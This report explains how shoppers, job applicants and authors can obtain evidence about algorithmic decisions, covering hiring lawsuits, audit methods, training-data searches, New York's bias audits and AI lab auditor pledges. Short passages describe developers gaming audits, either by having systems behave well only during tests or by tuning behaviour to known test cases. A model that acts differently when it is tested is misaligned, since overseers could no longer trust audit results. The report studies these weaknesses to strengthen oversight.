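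None of these rights would normally explain a grocery price. Since November 2025, a narrower New York rule has required companies to display a notice when an algorithm sets a price using the customer's personal data. EU law has required online sellers to disclose automated personalised pricing since May 2022. Neither notice has to show what other customers pay. If Instacart assigned prices at random, as it says, neither rule would have required a notice, because the company would not have used personal data to set the price.

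Under her right to know, the shopper can still find out what personal information the company holds about her, but not why her eggs cost $4.79. The California Attorney General describes this right alongside the Instacart findings.

### How job applicants came to sue

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI in January 2026 without having obtained their scores. They had applied for jobs through employers' websites that used Eightfold's software, and the web address of such a page can include the company's name. Eightfold also advertises that its software rates how well candidates match a job. The plaintiffs therefore had good reason to think Eightfold had scored them, but they didn't know what the scores were or whether an employer had relied on them.

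Their complaint argues that the scores, from 0 to 5, are consumer reports. If so, applicants should have received the same notices, copies of their reports and chance to correct mistakes as people who undergo background checks. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued guidance that took a similar view of algorithmic scores about workers, but it withdrew the guidance in May 2025. Eightfold denies scraping social media and says it uses data that candidates share or employers provide.

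This argument suits people who can't see how a system works, because the plaintiffs don't have to prove that the scores were biased or that a low one cost them a job. They mainly have to show that the law covers the reports Eightfold supplied and that Eightfold didn't follow the law's rules. Damages for a wilful violation range from $100 to $1,000 per person even without proof of financial loss. On 1 October 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) described the case as still testing whether the consumer-report law covers such tools.

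In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, another maker of hiring software, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

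Mobley's evidence that software had rejected him included a rejection that arrived at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In July 2024 a federal judge treated this as support for his claim that the process was automated, and allowed the case to continue. A fast rejection at night is good evidence that no person read the application. It is much weaker evidence of AI, because a simple rule could reject everyone who gave the wrong answer to a question about qualifications. It is not evidence of discrimination unless some groups are rejected this way more often than others.

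To show that, Mobley needs records about many applicants. In May 2025 the judge allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. In June 2026 she refused to throw out the claims under California law, because Workday is headquartered in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

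### Getting evidence as well as an explanation

Even a good explanation may not help someone challenge a decision. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that her debts are too high for her income. She still can't check whether the lender calculated her debt-to-income ratio correctly or whether a correction would change the result. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, argues that people need access to evidence as well as an explanation, and supports this with a study of 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025 about algorithmic decisions.

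| Access to evidence | Resolved cases | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 51 | 45 | 88% |
| Partial | 58 | 56 | 97% |
| Full or partial | 109 | 101 | 93% |
| None | 11 | 1 | 9% |

Success means a judgment or official finding against the organisation, a court order, or a settlement of at least $50,000. The other 48 cases were still in progress. Cases with full access did slightly worse than those with partial access because they included six lawsuits against online platforms. All six failed because American law shields platforms from many claims about what their users post.

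Detailed explanations made little difference. People who had access to evidence succeeded in 34 of 36 cases where the organisation had given a detailed explanation and in 33 of 35 where it had given none. Four people received a detailed explanation but no evidence, and all four lost.

The difference between 93 and 9 per cent doesn't show that giving people evidence would let them win. Lawyers tend to turn down cases they can't prove, and a claimant who obtains the records and finds nothing wrong may drop the case. Judges are also more likely to order disclosure in strong cases. Stewart accepts that such selection effects almost certainly explain the pattern and presents the study as a diagnosis of where cases fail.

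The coding may exaggerate the difference too. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the claimants could make a specific, testable claim about the system, such as that it penalised applicants over 50. People with strong cases are more likely to be able to make such a claim, so the measure of access partly reflects the strength of the case. Stewart was the only coder, and reached the same verdict on access in 47 of 50 cases when recoding them two weeks later. This shows consistency, but not that another person would have agreed. The paper's tables also give slightly different counts of failed cases.

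The figure for people without evidence is especially uncertain. One of the 11 finished cases succeeded, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to about 41 per cent, even if there were no selection bias. Another 17 cases in this group had not finished.

Stewart proposes letting people test the system used to decide their case. Someone who receives an adverse decision would have 30 days to ask to run altered copies of their file through the same version of the software. They could try up to 50 copies and see the scores, but not the model or its training data. The organisation would have to justify any large difference between copies that should score alike.

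In Stewart's example, a 58-year-old called Maria scores 0.42 on a hiring test with a pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. This doesn't prove illegal discrimination, but the employer now has to explain why the date matters. The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling points toward a similar approach, except that the company, rather than Maria, would choose which changes to describe.

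One applicant used this method on the tutoring company iTutorGroup. She was rejected immediately, then applied again with a later date of birth and got an interview. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, took up her complaint and alleged that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023. Her test worked because the rule was simple and she could apply twice. Many employers recognise repeat applications, and a small change in a hidden score might not alter the outcome.

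Letting people try 50 versions would also create false alarms if the software's scores vary by chance. Suppose that each harmless change has a 5 per cent chance of producing a difference large enough to count. The chance of at least one false alarm in 50 independent attempts is then

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$$

Maria could guard against this by submitting her unchanged file several times to see how much its score varies, and then repeating any change that seemed to matter. One of Stewart's criteria requires at least three changes that point the same way, but a single result can meet the others.

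A company could also cheat by making its software behave well only during tests, as some carmakers did with emissions. Stewart proposes that regulators make unannounced checks to compare the test version with the one that makes real decisions, which an applicant couldn't do from a test page.

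## What can an auditor with access establish?

An auditor who can search a developer's training data can usually tell whether a particular book is in it, without a statistical test. An auditor with an employer's decision logs can look up an applicant's score. But both checks depend on the company handing over complete records, and few audits have had access to either the training data or the logs.

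### Why querying a system isn't enough

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who can only query a system will miss a lot, partly because they can't distinguish the model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it. Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot for the opening of the novelist's book and it declines. The model may never have trained on the book, or it may have memorized every page while a filter blocks the output. An auditor with the model's weights could bypass the filter and compute the passage's probability directly. To find out where the developer got the book, the auditor would also need the training data and its accompanying records.

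Querying also has the weakness that a developer who knows which test cases an auditor will use can change the system's behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

Later in 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* was more favourable to queries because they work on any kind of model, show how the system behaves, and carry less risk of leaking trade secrets. The paper also discusses when an auditor needs more than queries.

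An auditor who queries a hiring tool can learn a lot about whether it scores older applicants lower, but can't learn from those queries whether it scored a particular man last March. Queries also can't show whether a developer copied a particular novel.

Access has improved little since then. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 most outside evaluators of leading AI systems still had the same access as ordinary users.

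### Searching the training data

An auditor needs an index to search trillions of words quickly. Shi and colleagues used one called infini-gram, which is based on a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow each position. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list, so a computer can find them by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search, as you might look up a name in a telephone directory. A list of a trillion positions takes about 40 halvings.

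A search for a whole chapter would fail if the developer's copy differed by one comma. Auditors therefore split the text into short overlapping sequences, often 13 tokens long, and calculate what share of them occur anywhere in the training data:

$$\eta = \frac{|\{g \in G : \text{count}(g) > 0\}|}{|G|}$$

Here $G$ is the set of sequences in the text, and $\text{count}(g)$ is the number of times sequence $g$ occurs in the training data.

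Suppose the auditor searches for a 100-word passage and, for simplicity, counts each word as one token. The passage contains 88 sequences of 13 words. Changing a word in the middle breaks the 13 sequences that include it. The table shows the verdict under two thresholds, assuming nothing else in the training data matches.

| What the training data contains | Matching sequences | Overlap | Found at 20%? | Found at 80%? |
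|---|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | 88 | 100% | Yes | Yes |
| A copy with one word changed | 75 | 85% | Yes | Yes |
| A copy with two words changed, far apart | 62 | 70% | Yes | No |
| A review that quotes 30 words in a row | 18 | 20.5% | Yes | No |
| A copy with every 13th word changed | 0 | 0% | No | No |

The right threshold depends on which mistake the auditor most wants to avoid. Shi and colleagues needed texts that the model had not trained on, so they set the threshold at 20 per cent, and the texts they kept had an average overlap of 5.31 per cent. Under the 80 per cent threshold of an earlier benchmark, the copy with two changed words would have counted as unseen.

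An auditor trying to prove that a developer used a book has the opposite problem, because at a 20 per cent threshold a single quotation in a review could be enough. A higher threshold helps, but opening the documents that contain the matches is better. If one file contains matches from every chapter, it is almost certainly a copy of the book, but if the matches are scattered across a hundred reviews, the developer may never have had the book itself.

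Neither threshold catches the copy in the last row, although 93 of its 100 words are unchanged. Both would also miss a translation, or a text reworded like those in the experiments by Ertan and colleagues. Shorter sequences would catch more altered copies but would also match common phrases more often. A search that finds nothing therefore shows only that the files contain no close copy, which is still far more informative than a negative result from a membership test.

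### Planting test records

A search can show that a patient's record was in the training data, but not how much the finished model reveals about it. If the developer cooperates, an auditor can measure this by planting invented records in the training data. In 2023, Thomas Steinke, Milad Nasr and Matthew Jagielski showed how to take this measurement with a single training run.

Suppose the auditor writes 1,000 invented patient records and tosses a coin for each. The developer adds a record to the training data only if its coin came up heads. After training, an analyst who hasn't seen the results examines the model and guesses which records were included. The analyst can skip any record they are unsure about.

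If the model reveals nothing about individual records, the guesses will be right about half the time. Some developers promise differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the model. The limit is a number called $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), and in the simplest version of the guarantee it caps the expected share of correct guesses:

$$\text{share correct} \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

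With an $\varepsilon$ of 0, the cap is 50 per cent, and with an $\varepsilon$ of 1 it is 73 per cent. If the analyst gets 90 out of 100 guesses right, that score corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of 2.2. After allowing for luck, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that $\varepsilon$ is at least 1.6, so a developer that promised a limit of 1 has broken that promise.

As with the random marks that owners plant, the auditor doesn't need to find comparable texts. The result shows the minimum that the training process leaks about records like the planted ones, since a more skilful analyst might have guessed better. A real patient can't use it to find out whether the developer used her record.

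### Reading the decision logs

The rejected applicant would learn more from a log of the hiring software's decisions. A complete log includes the data the software used, the version that was running, the score, the time, and what the employer did next. Many systems don't keep this record in a convenient form. *Pramana* (2026), which proposes a way for AI agents to record evidence for their claims, notes that auditing a black-box hiring tool means reconstructing each candidate's score from logs.

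Logs for many applicants might prove that low scores caused rejections, which a single case can't do. Suppose an employer says its recruiters read every application and make up their own minds. The auditor finds that 2 per cent of applicants who scored 2.9 got an interview, compared with 30 per cent of those who scored 3.1. Applicants with such similar scores should be similar in other ways, so the employer was probably using 3 as a cut-off. Under the *SCHUFA* ruling, this could help an applicant in the EU argue that the score was itself an automated decision.

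The auditor has to obtain the logs before the employer deletes them. The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs for at least six months, but for hiring tools this duty doesn't start until December 2027. An applicant who becomes suspicious a year after a rejection may find that the logs have already been deleted.

### What European authorities test for

European data protection authorities are interested in membership and extraction tests because a model that reveals nobody's personal data may count as anonymous and fall outside the GDPR. A developer therefore wants the tests to fail, unlike the novelist, for whom a successful test would be evidence that a developer used her book.

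The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract that data from it or obtain it through queries. An authority can consider, among other evidence, how well the model resists membership inference, extraction and similar attacks. If the developer's documents don't show that it took effective measures to make the model anonymous, the authority can conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

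This standard gives developers a reason to prefer weak tests. A developer could make a leaky model look anonymous by testing it without a reference model, on records that appeared only once in the training data. An authority should therefore ask which test the developer used, how often the tested records appeared in the training data, and what share of them the test identified at a low false positive rate.

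In July 2025, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, published guidance on how developers can assess whether a model is anonymous, including by attacking it themselves. A month earlier, it had announced PANAME, an 18-month project with the country's cybersecurity agency and two other partners to build a software library for testing whether models reveal personal data. Standard tools would make it harder for a developer to choose a favorable test, but the results would still apply to the model as a whole, not to any one person's data.

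### Researchers' access to platforms

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers study how large platforms rank posts and target adverts. It covers platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks their independence, funding and data security. If the regulator approves the project, it orders the platform to provide the data.

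Researchers have been able to apply for non-public data since 29 October 2025. The Commission's examples of what they can request include data on personalised recommendations, advert targeting and tests of new features. XRay and AdFisher had to infer this kind of information from the adverts their test accounts received.

An ordinary user can't apply to find out why she saw a particular advert. The research must concern "systemic risks", such as effects on fundamental rights or elections, and the researchers must protect the personal data they receive. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request if the platform doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would create serious security problems or expose trade secrets.

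Researchers have had trouble getting even public data, which Article 40 also covers. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

### New York's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required any employer that uses an automated hiring tool to have it independently audited for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. Fines start at $500 for a first violation, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

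The main result of each audit is the impact ratio:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of a group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

Suppose the software passes 400 of 1,000 men and 240 of 800 women. The selection rates are 40 and 30 per cent, so the impact ratio for women is 0.75. Under a common American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. But *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law doesn't require the employer to do anything when an audit finds a disparity.

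A woman the software rejected would learn from the audits that it passed women less often than men, but not what score she got or whether it was fair. An older applicant would learn even less, because the audits cover race and sex but not age. They wouldn't have detected the age limits that iTutorGroup allegedly used.

Few employers have published an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (4.6 per cent) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3 per cent). The reports were often hard to find, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. Gerchick et al. (2025) had found 44 reports covering 116 audits by early November 2024, 16 months after enforcement began.

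These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. The law covers only software that largely determines the outcome, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An applicant can't tell whether an employer that has published nothing is ignoring the law, doesn't use such software, or has decided that its recruiters have the final say.

The city's enforcement hasn't resolved this. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance.

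The comptroller's audit also found that the city had received only two complaints about hiring tools in about two years, and that most test calls to its helpline never reached the right department. Relying on complaints was unlikely to work well anyway, because applicants have no reason to complain about software they don't know exists. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations.

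### Auditors for six AI companies

In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which they agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

The auditors will check whether each company's internal safety controls work. Those controls are meant to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). They cover risks from cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. In a December statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said the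 auditor's job is "to monitor model safety".

None of this covers whose data a company trained on, or how a system built on its model treated an applicant or a shopper. The auditors will report to a committee of the company's own board, and the accord as Mascellino describes it doesn't require them to publish anything, so a company could pass its audit without the novelist learning anything about her book.

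Brundage and colleagues propose somewhat broader audits. These include risks to users' privacy from a model's behaviour, so an auditor might test whether a model reveals personal data. But copyright and unfair prices are not among the main categories.

### When the company picks the auditor

The six companies will hire their own auditors, as employers in New York do (*Auditing Work*, 2024). An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators of leading AI models depend on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. In New York, three firms produced more than half of the published audits, according to *Local Law 144 statistics*, so losing one large client may matter a lot to an auditor.

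Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that people wait before moving between auditing firms and the companies they audit, and that standard contracts stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. They also want an oversight body for auditors, modelled on the one for American accounting firms.

Even an independent auditor may get incomplete records. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, from audits that rely heavily on what the company says to audits that could rule out serious deception. They think the two highest levels are not yet feasible.

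An audit can also be accurate but examine the wrong system. Developers keep many versions of their models, including some fine-tuned for particular customers. A search of the main model's training data wouldn't find a patient's record that was used only to fine-tune a version for a hospital supplier. Results can go out of date within days, for example if a shop changes its pricing software the week after an audit.

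### Secure rooms and cryptographic proofs

Developers often say they can't share training data because it might leak. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the developer's premises in a secure room, and compare this with international inspections of nuclear facilities. Auditors could also write their tests using a mock model and mock data, and the developer would then run those tests on the real model and data.

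A secure room makes it harder to copy the data, but doesn't guarantee that the developer has put all of it in the room. The auditor also depends on the company's equipment, as the news publishers found when OpenAI accidentally erased some of their search results.

Cryptography can prevent a developer from secretly changing the training data later. Before training, the developer computes a hash of each document, a short string that changes completely if even one character of the document changes. It then combines the hashes in pairs, repeats this with the results until one hash is left, and publishes that hash. If the developer later removes or alters a document, the hash recomputed from the data will no longer match the published one.

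With this structure, called a Merkle tree, the developer can prove that a document is in a collection of a billion by revealing about 30 hashes, one for each round of pairing. If the developer sorted the documents' hashes first, it can also prove that a document is absent, by showing that the hashes that would come just before and after it are next to each other. But this rules out only an identical file, because a copy of the novel with one extra comma would have an entirely different hash.

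The published hash also doesn't prove that the developer trained the model on that collection and nothing else. In 2023, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a way to check this. The developer saves the model at regular points during training and keeps a record of the data used in between. The auditor then picks some of these intervals and repeats the training. If the result closely matches the next saved model, the record for that interval is probably accurate.

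Repeating a sample of training intervals works better for catching large omissions than for finding one book. Suppose there are 100 intervals, the auditor repeats five, and the developer secretly used the novel in one. The auditor has a 5 per cent chance of checking the right interval. Computers also don't always reproduce a training run exactly, so the auditor has to allow for small differences in the weights, and one book changes them so little that its effect could fall within that allowance.

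A zero-knowledge proof could in principle verify every training step without revealing the data, but generating one takes a lot of computation. A 2024 system called Kaizen needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million weights. Large language models have thousands of times as many weights and train for many steps.

Even a perfect proof would cover only what happened after the developer hashed its dataset. The developer could have downloaded pirated books, reworded them and then hashed the new versions. An auditor could discover this only from records made before the hashing.

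### Does anyone tell the person affected?

Stewart notes that audits examine whole populations, while someone challenging a decision needs evidence about their own case. Usually nobody provides that evidence. The Bartz settlement list is a rare exception, because it was made from a company's records and authors could search it for their own books.

Telling people individually would require a way to link each record to a person, a way to reach that person, and a legal duty to tell them. An employer already has each job applicant's score and email address, so it could include the score in the rejection email, along with the software version and a link to the latest audit.

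The hospital may have removed patients' names before it shared the records. If so, the supplier could send back the numbers of the records it used, and the hospital could match them to names and write to the patients.

People whose writing a developer collected from the web are harder to notify. A forum post may identify its author only by a username, and the GDPR excuses organisations from contacting people individually if that would take disproportionate effort. A search page would avoid the problem, because the developer wouldn't need to know who anyone was. The novelist could paste in a few paragraphs and see whether they matched anything in the training data.

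Such a page would need safeguards, since the training data may include other people's private information. Requiring at least 13 consecutive words would prevent someone from typing in a neighbour's name and reading whatever came up. But a person who knew the first 12 words of a sentence in a medical record could still try different diagnoses as the thirteenth word until the page showed a match. The developer would therefore also have to limit repeated searches.
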